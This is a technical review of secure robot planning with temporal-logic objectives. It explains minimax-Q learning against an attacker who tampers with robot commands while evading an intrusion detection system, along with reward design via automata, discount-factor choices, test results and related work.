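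Their remedy is to discount future rewards more heavily, so that waiting reduces the planner's return more. At γ = 0.999, the value in their tests, a delay of 30 steps reduces the return by only 3%, which hardly discourages the planner from waiting for a false alarm. At γ = 0.9, the same delay would reduce it by 96%. But the guarantee for their learning method holds only when γ is close enough to 1, where the remedy is weakest. The short high alert in the tests probably limits the problem more than discounting does, because a planner gains little from two protected steps.

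A direct solution is to charge for each false alarm, as Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, do. Their attacker feeds false travel times to navigation apps to send drivers on slow routes, and their defender decides at each step whether to raise an alert. The defender minimises

total travel time + C × (number of false alerts)

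where C is a fixed cost. An unnecessary alert now has to save enough travel time to pay for itself. The defender in this game only raises alerts and doesn't steer the vehicles, but the same term could go into a planner's objective. It would not fit into an LTL formula, which is only true or false, so the planner would need a second objective alongside the probability of winning.

Penalizing the planner for false alarms also gives the attacker a reason to cause them. In a game from the thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a controller decides at each step whether to restore a computer to a clean state or wait. The attacker can try to break in or deliberately set off a false alarm, and it gains from every unnecessary recovery. The attacker in Bozkurt and colleagues' game has no such motive, because the planner receives no penalty for inspecting.

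### What the inspection catches

High alert is assumed to catch every attack made while it lasts. If it missed one in ten, a Case I attacker next to the danger zone could attack during an alert and win with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, rather than 0 as in the model. An inspection that compares the order sent with the order carried out could be nearly perfect, but only if the attacker can't tamper with the record of either.

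The model also favors the attacker because attacks that set off the alarm don't count as detected. Under the rule in the tests, the attacker can alter two orders in a row, stop during the two steps of high alert, and start again. Suppose the attacker reverses every order except during high alert. Away from the walls, each reversed order causes an anomaly, and the attacker waits longer whenever a chance slip extends the alert. A direct calculation shows that this attacker alters about 44% of all orders and the IDS never detects it.

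The same attacker would keep the system on high alert about 56% of the time, compared with 7% in normal operation. An operator who counted alarms would soon become suspicious, even if every inspection found nothing. A monitor that recorded the direction of each move would expose the attacker within a few steps. A planner that does well here has beaten many attackers that a better monitor would expose, so its worst-case probability of success may be lower than necessary.

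### When a detected attacker stays

The assumption that detection removes the attacker has the opposite effect and may make the planner look safer than it is. Eghtesad and colleagues also assume that a correct alert stops all further false data. This is plausible for a navigation service, which can fall back on historical averages or trusted road sensors, but a robot whose attacker controls the link to its motors may have no second link to switch to.

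In other security models, removal is not assumed to be permanent. In the game FlipIt, which *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends to include insiders, an attacker and a defender take turns seizing control of a shared resource, and neither can shut the other out for good. Each player's payoff rises with the share of time they are in control and falls with each seizure they make.

In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) study how a system can recover while its attacker remains active. In their model of a factory, a supervisor disables certain events, such as the start of a machine, to keep the plant out of unsafe states, and the attacker can re-enable some of them. After detecting an attack, the supervisor steers the plant into a region where none of the vulnerable events can occur, and keeps it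 there. The path to that region must avoid vulnerable and unsafe states, and no chain of events outside the supervisor's control may lead from the path to such a state.

Such a path does not always exist, and Oliveira and colleagues define the condition under which a system has one after every possible attack. They still assume that the supervisor notices each attack at once, and they take the safe region as given. The more events the attacker can re-enable, the smaller that region tends to be.

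The grid robot has no such region, because its attacker can replace any order in any cell. If the operator could not remove that attacker, detection would not help the planner, whose guarantee would fall to the worst-case probability of completing φ_TASK against an attacker with no reason to hide.

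## How does the planner learn a secure strategy without a model?

Bozkurt and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know the game's transition probabilities or which moves are possible, so the planner has to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, but the winning condition (the attacker is detected or the task is done) doesn't come with rewards. The researchers therefore need rewards that lead the planner to the strategy most likely to satisfy that condition.

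### Why ordinary rewards fail

The obvious reward for the task "visit b for ever and leave the danger zone a for good", or □◇b ∧ ◇□¬a, is 1 for each visit to b. This reward can favour a strategy that usually fails, because it counts visits, while the task only requires that they never stop. In an example invented for this report, a safe patrol always succeeds by passing through b every ten steps for ever. A gamble leaves the robot parked on b with probability 0.2 and otherwise traps it somewhere else, so it usually fails. The gamble still earns 0.2 per step on average, compared with 0.1 for the patrol, and the planner prefers it at any discount factor above 0.9.

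A penalty for entering the danger zone doesn't solve the problem. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a loop that visits b nine times and a once still earns a positive total reward, although the robot keeps returning to the zone. A larger penalty only raises the number of visits to b needed to offset it. The penalty also applies to a robot that crosses the zone once at the start and then does everything right. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 method that used constant positive and negative rewards in this way, and notes that later work showed it to be incorrect.

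*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that discounted rewards can fail even for the task "reach b". Suppose a fast route reaches b with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck, while a slow route always gets there eventually. The slow route is the right choice, but if it is slow enough, discounting makes it worth less than the fast one. The designer has to fix the rewards and the discount factor without knowing how long the slow route takes, so for any choice, there is some environment in which the planner learns the wrong route.

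### Turning the formula into an automaton

The method comes from *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on games in general. It first translates the winning condition into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time. The automaton's current state and the label it reads determine its next state.

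The automaton has one or more pairs (C, B), depending on the formula, where C is a set of bad states and B is a set of good states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits B infinitely often and C only finitely often. The automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

An automaton with three states is enough for the task with b and a. It goes to a bad state whenever the robot is in a, to a good state whenever the robot is at b and outside a, and to a neutral state otherwise. Early visits to a don't violate the task as long as they eventually stop. For the stricter task "never enter a", the automaton needs a failure state that it can't leave.

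Researchers working on a single planner had moved away from Rabin automata. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) used limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have a good set but no bad one. Instead, such an automaton lets the planner declare at some point that, for example, the robot will never enter *a* again. A planner with no opponent can wait until the declaration is safe, but in a game there may be no safe moment, because the attacker can see the declaration and respond to it. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore went back to Rabin automata.

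### Pairing the automaton with the game

The learner runs the automaton alongside the robot and treats the two as a single state ⟨s, q⟩, where s is the state of the game and q the state of the automaton. The result is the product game. Its transition probabilities are

P(⟨s′, q′⟩ | ⟨s, q⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s) is the label of s, and δ is the automaton's transition rule. The designer knows δ because it comes from the formula, so P is still the only unknown. A product state belongs to the good or bad set if its automaton state does.

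The automaton's state gives the planner a memory. A robot that patrols between b and c has to cross the same corridor cell in one direction after visiting b and in the other after visiting c, so the planner's table needs a row for each combination of cell and automaton state. With a single accepting pair, neither player needs any memory beyond the current product state.

This memory could give the planner information it shouldn't have, because the automaton also reads the label "attack". Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by writing the detection formula so that attacks matter only after an alarm. An attack before the alarm leaves the automaton's state unchanged, so the planner can't react to it.

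### Rewards that add up to a probability

The learner gives a small reward in B and uses three discount factors, with γ_C < γ_B < γ < 1:

| Current state | Reward R | Discount Γ |
|---|---|---|
| In B | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| In C | 0 | γ_C |
| Anywhere else | 0 | γ |

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all the states before it:

G = Σ R(sᵢ) × Γ(s₀) Γ(s₁) … Γ(sᵢ₋₁)

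This can be thought of as a random chance of stopping the run at each step. With γ = 0.9999, γ_B = 0.99 and γ_C = 0.9, each visit to B has a 1% chance of stopping the run as a win. Each visit to C has a 10% chance of stopping it as a loss, and every other step has a 0.01% chance of stopping it as a loss. The expected return is the probability that the run stops as a win, so it lies between 0 and 1.

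Two loops, also invented for this report, show what these numbers do. Suppose the robot repeats a ten-step loop that passes through B once and never through C. Counted from B, its return v satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9999⁹ × v, so

v = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999⁹) ≈ 0.92

If one of the nine ordinary states is in C instead, then

v = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9999⁸) ≈ 0.09

In each round of this second loop, the lottery is about ten times as likely to stop in C as in B. The planner therefore strongly prefers the loop that satisfies the task, even though both loops visit B equally often.

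The correct values are 1 and 0. The returns approach these values as all three discount factors approach 1, provided 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B, and 1 − γ_B shrinks faster than 1 − γ_C. The next table compares the discount factors above with a set closer to 1.

| Loop | γ = 0.9999, γ_B = 0.99, γ_C = 0.9 | γ = 0.999999, γ_B = 0.999, γ_C = 0.968 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, through B only | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
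| 10 steps, through B and C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps, through B only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |

The long loop satisfies the task as fully as the short one, but at the lower discounts its return is barely higher than the failing loop's. The longer the robot needs between visits to B, the closer to 1 the discounts have to be.

The companion paper's proof extends this reasoning to every pair of strategies. Once both players fix their strategies, a run in a finite game eventually settles, with probability 1, into a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The return from this group approaches 1 if the group contains a state in B and none in C. It approaches 0 if the group contains a state in C, and is exactly 0 if the group contains neither.

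What happens before a run settles should not affect its return. Three early visits to C multiply the return by 0.9³, or 0.73, at the lower discounts, and by 0.91 at the higher ones. The effect disappears as the discounts approach 1, which is what "leave the danger zone for good" requires. If a strategy settles in a good group in 70% of runs, its expected return therefore approaches 0.7.

### Minimax-Q

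The learner estimates these returns with minimax-Q, an extension of Q-learning to two opposing players that Michael Littman introduced in 1994. Every table entry estimates the planner's return, including the entries for the attacker's moves. After action a leads from s to s′, the learner updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s) + Γ(s) V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s and s′ are now product states, and

V(s′) = max Q(s′, a′) if the planner moves in s′
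V(s′) = min Q(s′, a′) if the attacker moves in s′

Chance makes no choices, so its moves are simply part of the transition from s to s′.

Suppose the planner's entry for ordering North in some cell is 0.8 and α = 0.5. The attacker can leave the order unchanged or replace it with East, South or West, and the entries for these four options are 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. The lowest is 0.3, so the planner's entry for North drops halfway towards it, to about 0.55. This happens even if the attacker left the order unchanged, because the update uses the attacker's best option rather than the one it took.

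Ordinary Q-learning would record an attacked move as an outcome of the planner's own order. Minimax-Q gives the replacement an entry of its own. The complete algorithm is short:

1. Translate φ_WIN into a deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. Pair its states with those of the game.
3. Play many episodes. In each state, the player whose turn it is usually takes the action with its best entry and sometimes a random one. Update the table after every move.
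4. After training, take the action with the highest entry in each of the planner's states.
5. When the robot is in use, run the automaton alongside it to keep track of q.

The learner plays both sides, so training requires no real attacker. But the robot must carry out the attacker's orders during training, including those that send it into the danger zone. Few operators would allow this on a real machine, so in practice training needs a simulator. Someone still has to build a model of the world, although the learner only samples from it and never uses its probabilities directly.

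### What the guarantee covers

Bozkurt and colleagues guarantee that minimax-Q converges to a strategy that maximises the worst-case probability of winning, using finite memory and no randomisation. The guarantee requires that the winning condition translate into an automaton with a single accepting pair and that γ exceed some threshold γ′ below 1. As in ordinary Q-learning, the learner also has to keep trying every action in every state and lower the learning rate suitably.

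A threshold exists because a finite game has only finitely many deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state. Any two of their success probabilities are therefore either equal or separated by at least some minimum gap. Once every strategy's return differs from its success probability by less than half that gap, a strategy with a higher success probability also has a higher return.

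The proof doesn't give a value for γ′, which depends on the gap and on how long the robot takes to settle and to return to B. The designer knows none of these without a model. Alur and colleagues point out the same weakness in other methods that are correct for some discount factor but provide no way to compute it. Their result on "reach b" suggests that choosing the discount factor in advance can't remove this weakness.

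The finished table doesn't show whether γ was high enough, either. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the companion paper, measures the worst-case probability of success of its learned grid strategies with PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model. A designer without a model could train again with a higher γ and see whether the strategy changes, but an unchanged strategy wouldn't prove that the original γ was high enough.

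The convergence guarantee also assumes endless training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that for tasks whose outcome depends on infinitely many steps, no learner can be sure after finitely many samples that its strategy is close to optimal. Suppose a patrol route has a one-in-a-million chance per step of dropping the robot into a trap. An endless patrol is certain to fail, but 100,000 steps of training on that route would miss the trap about 90% of the time. This limitation matters much less for a robot that will run for only a few thousand steps.

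For a single planner with no attacker, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) removes the need to know a threshold. It translates the task into an average reward per step, where the reward can depend on a finite memory, and then solves a sequence of discounted problems. The resulting strategies approach the optimum in the limit, but the designer still can't calculate beforehand how long they will take to get close to it.

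### Choosing the discount factor

A γ close to 1 makes learning slow. If a dead end has a true value of 0 but a table entry of 1, each update multiplies the entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.05, the error halves after about 14,000 updates at γ = 0.999, and after about 140,000 at γ = 0.9999. Starting the whole table at zero helps with dead ends, but not with loops that looked good until the attacker learned how to block them.

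At γ = 1 the error never shrinks. Xuan and colleagues show the consequences in an example with three states and a single planner. One action leads to a good state with value 1, which the robot never leaves, and the other leads to a dead end. With γ = 1, the equation for the dead end only requires its value to equal itself, so 2 satisfies it as well as 0. A planner with 2 in its table would choose the dead end. Several published methods allowed γ = 1, but Xuan and colleagues prove that γ = 1 is safe only if something else forces the values of such dead ends to zero.

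Bozkurt and colleagues recommend starting with a smaller γ and raising it slowly until the learner reaches a satisfactory strategy. They also recommend a smaller γ when the planner causes false alarms.

Discounting is a makeshift remedy because it penalises every delay, whatever its purpose. At γ = 0.99, thirty extra steps multiply the return by 0.74, whether the planner spends them waiting for a false alarm or taking a detour around the danger zone. A detour that succeeds 90% of the time under attack is then worth 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67, so the planner would instead choose a short route that succeeds 70% of the time.

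### Tasks with several accepting pairs

Some tasks need more than one accepting pair. In an example from the companion paper, the task is to visit b and c forever and eventually stay in region d or eventually stay in region e. The automaton has one pair for each of these two regions because each gives a way to succeed.

The companion paper handles k pairs by making k copies of the game, one for each pair. The planner can jump between copies, but each jump passes through a state in C, so to succeed it must eventually stop jumping and satisfy the pair of the copy it is in. The learned strategy succeeds at least as often as the planner can force the game into a state from which the planner is certain to satisfy some single pair.

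This lower bound can be far too low. In the paper's counterexample, the attacker repeatedly sends the game to either s₁ or s₂. The planner wins if the game visits s₁ infinitely often, or if it visits s₂ infinitely often and s₁ only finitely often. One of these must happen, so the planner always wins. But the lower bound is 0, because the attacker can defeat the first condition by always choosing s₂, or the second by choosing s₁ infinitely often. In a larger game of this kind, the returns would give the planner no reason to prefer a good action to a bad one.

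The follow-up removes this weakness by replacing the Rabin automaton with a parity automaton. Each automaton transition has a colour, a number from 0 to κ − 1, and a run succeeds if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. For a small ε, a state with colour c has a discount of 1 − ε^(κ − c), and a reward of ε^(κ − c) if c is odd. As ε approaches 0, the return approaches the probability of success for any LTL formula, and the learned strategy is optimal once ε is small enough.

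A single Rabin pair corresponds to three colours: 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for everything else. With ε = 0.01, the discounts are 0.99, 0.9999 and 0.999999, the same values the companion paper used in its experiments. The principle is older than both papers. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) cites work from 2003 and 2005 for the result that the value of a parity game is a limit of discounted values.

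Generality slows learning. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, the discount for colour 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too close to 1 for practical learning. The follow-up therefore starts with a single colour and adds higher ones only when the game keeps visiting them, which preserves the optimality guarantee. Some of the difficulty comes from the games themselves, since even with a known model, *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic parity games as a long-standing open problem.

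### How large the automaton gets

Every automaton state adds another copy of the game to the table. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, the double-exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) equals 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6.

Common robot tasks are much easier. Bozkurt and colleagues recommend a restricted part of LTL, Generalized Rabin(1), which covers most of them and translates into automata of polynomial size with a single accepting pair. For "visit b, c, d and e in that order, and always avoid a", six states are enough, one for each number of completed visits from zero to four and one for failure. The follow-up's parity automata were also small, with four states for a grid task that combined patrolling, recharging and avoiding a danger zone, and three for a robot-arm task.

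The IDS adds little because it has to decide after finitely many steps. Its formula usually translates efficiently into a simple automaton with one final state, and the size of the product game grows only linearly with the size of that automaton. The detection rule in the tests needs about six states if the automaton moves once per round:

- no recent anomaly
- one anomaly in the last step
- high alert with two steps left
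- high alert with one step left
- attacker detected
- another attack after detection

Together with the six task states, that makes at most 36 copies of the grid. The IDS also leaves the number of accepting pairs unchanged, because the planner has won once a run satisfies φ_IDS, and the automaton can then stay in one extra good state forever. The guarantee therefore applies whenever the task alone needs only one pair. The learner can skip the attacker's turn after detection, since the attacker would lose the game by attacking again.

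"Linear" refers to the size of the IDS automaton, not to the length of the alarm window. An automaton that raises an alarm at the third anomaly within 20 steps must record when up to two anomalies occurred in the previous 19 steps, which takes 1 + 19 + 171 = 191 states, not counting those for the high alert.

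## What did the learned strategies do in tests, and does the method scale?

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, each with the slipping robot on a seven-by-nine grid. Two anomalies in a row set off the alarm, and the system then stayed on high alert for two steps. The attacker was the bolder Case II type, who accepts detection if the attack is likely enough to ruin the task. The learner trained on 512,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each starting from a random state.

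### The surveillance task

In the first task, the robot has to keep visiting cells b and c for ever and eventually stay inside a safe region d:

φ_TASK = □◇b ∧ □◇c ∧ ◇□d

The learned planner takes a much longer route between b and c than the direct one, which crosses only one cell. A planner that expected only slips would go straight across, because that cell and all its neighbours are inside the safe region, so a single slip from it can't take the robot out.

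When the robot is in the middle cell, the attacker can replace two successive orders with East. Each replacement works with probability 0.8, so the robot ends up outside the safe region with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Leaving the region once would not fail the task, which only requires that the robot eventually stop leaving. But the patrol never ends, and the attacker can attack at every crossing as long as it holds back during each high alert. If it does, the robot has about a 1 in 27,000 chance (0.36¹⁰) of getting through ten crossings without leaving the region. In an endless patrol, the short route's worst-case probability of success is zero, and it would still be zero if each attack worked only one time in a hundred.

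At the start of the long route, the learned attacker passes the planner's order on unchanged in three of the first four cells on the robot's most likely path. Bozkurt and colleagues explain that the attacker avoids an unnecessary anomaly early so that it can cause two in a row later, where they do more harm.

Under this alarm rule, the attacker only has to plan a few steps ahead, because one normal move clears an earlier anomaly. If the robot happens to slip on the move right after an early attack, the slip would set off the alarm and protect the robot for two more steps, perhaps just as it passes the edge of the safe region. A rule that counted anomalies over a longer window would force the attacker to ration them over more of the route.

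Elsewhere on the grid, the attacker pushes the robot out of the safe region and keeps it from reaching c. Bozkurt and colleagues found similar behaviour on the way back from c to b. They don't report how long the detour is or how often the robot succeeds on it under attack, so the test shows that the planner avoids an obvious trap but not how secure the detour is.

### The task sequence

The second task is to visit b, c, d and e in that order while always avoiding the danger zone a, and a single mistake means failure. Bozkurt and colleagues show the results for the last leg, from d to e.

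Before any anomaly, the planner's estimated probability of success is very low next to the danger zone, and it is significantly lower in the right part of the grid than in the left. A robot crossing from right to left can't avoid cells that have at most two other cells between them and the zone. From one of these cells, the attacker can reach the zone with three forced moves north:

1. The first forced move works with probability 0.8 and causes an anomaly.
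2. The second also works with probability 0.8. It sets off the alarm and leaves the robot next to the danger zone.
3. The attacker makes the third move on high alert. The IDS detects it, but the robot still enters the zone with probability 0.8.

The whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, so no planner can guarantee a success probability above 0.49 from that cell. More training wouldn't help, but a stricter alarm might. If a single anomaly were enough to put the system on high alert, the IDS would detect the second forced move while the robot was still outside the zone. However, the operator would then have to inspect the system after every slip, and the robot slips on one move in five.

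The third move makes sense only for a Case II attacker. Bozkurt and colleagues tested only Case II, so their results don't show how much higher the estimates would be against a Case I attacker, who would stop after the second move.

Once the system is on high alert, the attacker acts in only five cells. Four of them border the danger zone, and a 0.8 chance of winning outright from these cells is worth being caught. The fifth is the bottom-left corner, where the planner would win with a probability just below 1 if the attacker did nothing, so the attacker has almost nothing to lose by making a last attempt.

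The attack in the corner may partly be a side effect of discounting. At γ = 0.999, each step of delay lowers the planner's return by 0.1%, so an attack that only delays the robot scores slightly better than no attack. Discounting also explains some of the decline in the estimates with distance from e, but 20 extra steps lower them by only about 2%, which is far too little to explain the gap between the two sides of the grid.

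### What the tests left out

Bozkurt and colleagues did not use the same grids to test a planner that ignores attacks, for comparison. In the surveillance task, such a planner would take the short route, and its worst-case probability of success would be zero. In the task sequence, the benefit of secure planning is unknown. The ceiling of 0.49 applies to every planner that starts from the exposed cell, and an ordinary planner might do nearly as well there as the secure one.

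Bozkurt and colleagues also did not measure how much performance the robot loses to security when nobody attacks. The detour takes time, and because the first false alarm comes after 30 steps on average, a robot that spends longer on the same round goes through more inspections. They also don't report whether the learned planners trigger false alarms to gain protected steps.

The tests used no physical robot and no continuous state, such as an exact position or speed. Training still took 512,000 episodes, or up to 512 million steps, which is about 8 million for each of the 63 cells. A real robot making one move per second would need about 16 years to take 512 million steps.

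The table has up to 45,360 entries for the players' choices, because each cell needs 4 entries for the planner and 16 for the attacker in each of at most 36 automaton states. Training averaged more than 11,000 steps per entry. By comparison, at γ = 0.999 and the lowest learning rate, an error in the value of a dead end takes about 14,000 updates to halve. Bozkurt and colleagues don't report when the strategies stopped changing, so far fewer steps may have been enough.

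Tables also grow quickly as tasks get more complicated. Adding a second robot to the same grid, with an attacker who can alter both robots' orders, would make the table about 860 times as large. There would be 63² = 3,969 pairs of positions and 16 joint orders, each of which the attacker could replace with any of the 16.

### From a table to a robot arm

In their 2021 follow-up, Bozkurt and colleagues tested learning for temporal tasks more widely, but against a weaker adversary. On three small grids, the adversary could only deflect the robot sideways, with a total probability of at most 0.2 per move, and it had no detector to evade. The robot had to either patrol a workspace and recharge repeatedly or settle at a charging station, while always avoiding a danger zone.

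Learning time depended heavily on the reward scheme. On the second grid, the basic version of the method, which uses all the colours of the parity automaton from the start, had not converged by 100 million steps. A method that Hahn and colleagues published in 2020 had not converged even after a billion, because the probability of receiving a reward was only 10⁻⁸. Adding colours only when needed made learning much faster.

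A further shortcut makes the planner commit to one colour, which roughly means one way of succeeding, so that it needs only three discount factors. This version learned fastest on the second grid. It failed on the third because the adversary, unlike random disturbances, could see which way the planner had committed to and always push the robot out of it.

Bozkurt and colleagues then replaced the table with neural networks and used soft actor-critic (SAC) to control a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm had to keep touching two target positions, stay within a box around them and avoid an obstacle. At the start of each run, the adversary placed the obstacle at whichever of five random positions it estimated would be worst for the planner. The planner learned reasonable strategies after about 0.7 million steps and near-optimal ones after about 1.4 million.

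That is less than a three-hundredth of the training on the seven-by-nine grid, even though the arm's state is continuous. Neural networks help because training in one position carries over to similar ones, whereas each entry in a table has to be trained separately. But this opponent was much easier to plan against, because it made only one choice per run, before the arm moved, and the planner could see the obstacle. A stealthy attacker can interfere at every step, and the planner doesn't know when.

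The result is also less certain. The convergence guarantee applies to tables, not neural networks, and tests can cover only part of an endless task. Bozkurt and colleagues counted a 200-step run as a success if the arm reached each target at least five times in the second half without hitting the obstacle.

### Learning from the simulator's gradients

Rewards from temporal logic are sparse, which makes large tasks hard to learn. A robot may have to explore for a very long time before it satisfies enough of the formula to receive any reward. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) address this in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* with a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action would affect what happens next.

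The simulator's calculations are no use if the reward jumps between nothing and something. The method therefore softens the labels. Suppose g(s) is the margin by which state s meets a condition, for example how far a car's speed is below the limit. An ordinary label is true if g(s) is positive and false otherwise. The soft version assigns it a probability:

Pr(condition holds in s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

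The condition holds with probability 0.95 when the margin is 3 and 0.05 when it is −3. The automaton then has some probability of being in each of several states, and the reward is a smooth function of the robot's movements.

In one of the paper's examples, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop in a parking area 10 to 20 metres ahead, which requires slowing by 2.5 to 5 metres per second every second. With ordinary labels, a learner that brakes too gently gets almost the same feedback from every failed attempt. With soft labels, the simulator can calculate whether braking slightly harder would help. The calculated slope is still small when the braking is far from the right range, but it is much less noisy than one estimated by trial and error.

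Soft labels introduce their own error. A run that never satisfies the task can still collect a small reward at every step, and these rewards add up over a long run. With discount factors of 0.99 in good states and 0.9999 elsewhere, a failing run that counts as 0.1% successful at each step has a return of 0.09 instead of 0. The paper's bound on this error multiplies the probabilities of misreading each label. This would be valid only if the automaton could go wrong only when all the labels were misread at once. One misread label can be enough, so the error can be larger than the bound.

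The tests used four simulated machines. Each legged robot had to stay above a critical height, speed up and then come to a full stop. The next table compares PPO and SAC, which don't use the simulator's gradients, with two learning algorithms that do. The scores are returns between 0 and 1, which stand in for the probability of success. Each algorithm had five training runs of up to 100 million steps.

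| Machine | Numbers in the state | With gradients | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | At least one run learned nothing useful | No run learned anything useful |
| Hopper | 10 | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | Needed the full 100 million steps | One run got stuck |
| Cheetah | 17 | Above 0.9 | Fell short of the best policy | Got stuck in poor policies |
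| Ant (four legs) | 37 | Near-optimal | Fell short of the best policy | Fell short of the best policy |

Two further tests suggest that the gradient-based algorithms did better because of the soft labels. When they learned from ordinary labels, they mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. When the formulas were simpler, every algorithm scored above 0.9 on every robot, so the difficulty came mainly from the temporal task rather than the robots' bodies.

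None of these tests includes an attacker, and the method would be hard to transfer to secure planning as it stands. It requires the simulator's derivatives, whereas the secure planner only needs to sample moves. It also can't be applied directly to discrete problems such as the grid. Finally, the paper defines the robot's movements as deterministic, so an attacker who alters the robot's actions couldn't disguise the changes as random slips.

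### Real robots without attackers

Temporal-logic planners have run on real machines. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) ran a learned policy on a six-joint robot arm, which had to reach goals in a cluttered space like a storage cabinet without breaking safety constraints. Their method gives the network the current subgoal as well as the automaton's state. If the arm misses its goal and ends up somewhere else, the learner treats the attempt as a success at reaching that other place, so even failed attempts bring some reward.

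Manganaris and colleagues also had their planner learn to predict whether the smallest future safety margin will be negative, rather than the sum of all future safety costs. This yes-or-no prediction is easier to learn and would suit a task like "always avoid a", where one breach is as bad as ten. But their planner has no opponent, and a prediction learned without one would be too optimistic under attack.

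*Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) describes a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot that had to reach a target within a time window while avoiding obstacles. Its learned movements did not carry over perfectly from simulation, so the robot had to replan on the way. If designers set an IDS's alarm rule in simulation, the same mismatch would cause the robot's ordinary errors to trigger the alarm too often, and loosening the rule would let an attacker do more without being detected.

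Two other recent studies extend the range of tasks, though neither puts an attacker between the planner and the robot. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints to change its gait with its speed. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), a planner follows formulas it was not trained on by pursuing one subgoal after another. On three of the test formulas, it succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs, compared with 51% to 96% for four earlier methods.

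### Opponents without a reason to hide

Other work trains neural networks against an adversary but doesn't include intrusion detection. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the planner's. The adversary isn't penalized for conspicuous attacks, so the planner prepares for attacks that any monitor would catch and may become more cautious than necessary.

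This kind of game has an equilibrium if its states and actions are finite, but training doesn't necessarily find it. In practice, each side learns in turn while the other stays fixed, which *UACER* (2025) reports makes training unstable and slow to converge. Suppose a planner can choose between two corridors and the adversary can block one of them. The planner learns to take the left corridor, the adversary learns to block it, the planner switches to the right one, and the adversary follows, so neither settles on a strategy.

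In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study several learning agents, each pursuing its own temporal-logic task that has to end within a fixed number of steps. They chose not to make harming another agent a goal in itself, because planning against the worst possible behaviour can be overly conservative. This choice is reasonable for robots sharing a warehouse, but it gives no protection against sabotage.

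Adalat and colleagues' way of checking their results would still be useful for secure planning. After training, they freeze all the strategies and run fresh episodes to calculate confidence intervals for each agent's probability of success. They then search for a better response by each agent while the others stay fixed. For a secure planner, this would mean freezing the planner and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker did much more damage than the old one, the estimate of the planner's security would be too high. If it didn't, the result would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the planner secure, because the search might have missed a better attack.

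### The missing combination

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine the three parts of the secure-planning game: a temporal-logic task, an attacker who must evade an intrusion detection system, and a planner that uses deep learning. No one appears to have tried the original method on a real robot either. Research on attacks has advanced further. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to attack a simulated vehicle while evading a detector, and Fan and colleagues attacked a physical robot, but neither test involved a secure planner.

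Replacing the table with a neural network would not by itself fill this gap. On the grid, an anomaly occurs whenever the robot lands outside the expected cell. But a real robot never stops exactly where it should, so the designer has to decide how large an error counts as an anomaly. An attacker who knows that threshold can push the robot slightly off course at every step without ever causing an anomaly. A rule that counts anomalies would miss this drift, while a running total of the errors, like CUSUM, could detect it. The automaton has only finitely many states, so it can't store such a total exactly. The designer would have to round the total or give it to the network as an extra input.

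## Can a planner without a model tell that its feedback is forged?

In the secure-planning game, the planner always sees where the robot really is. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker controls the sensor link as well as the commands, and can drive the robot anywhere while sending the planner a simulation of a normal run. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can check whether the reported states follow them, but a planner trained by Q-learning has only a table of expected rewards. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that the planner can sometimes use this table to detect the forgery.

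### An attacker who learns first

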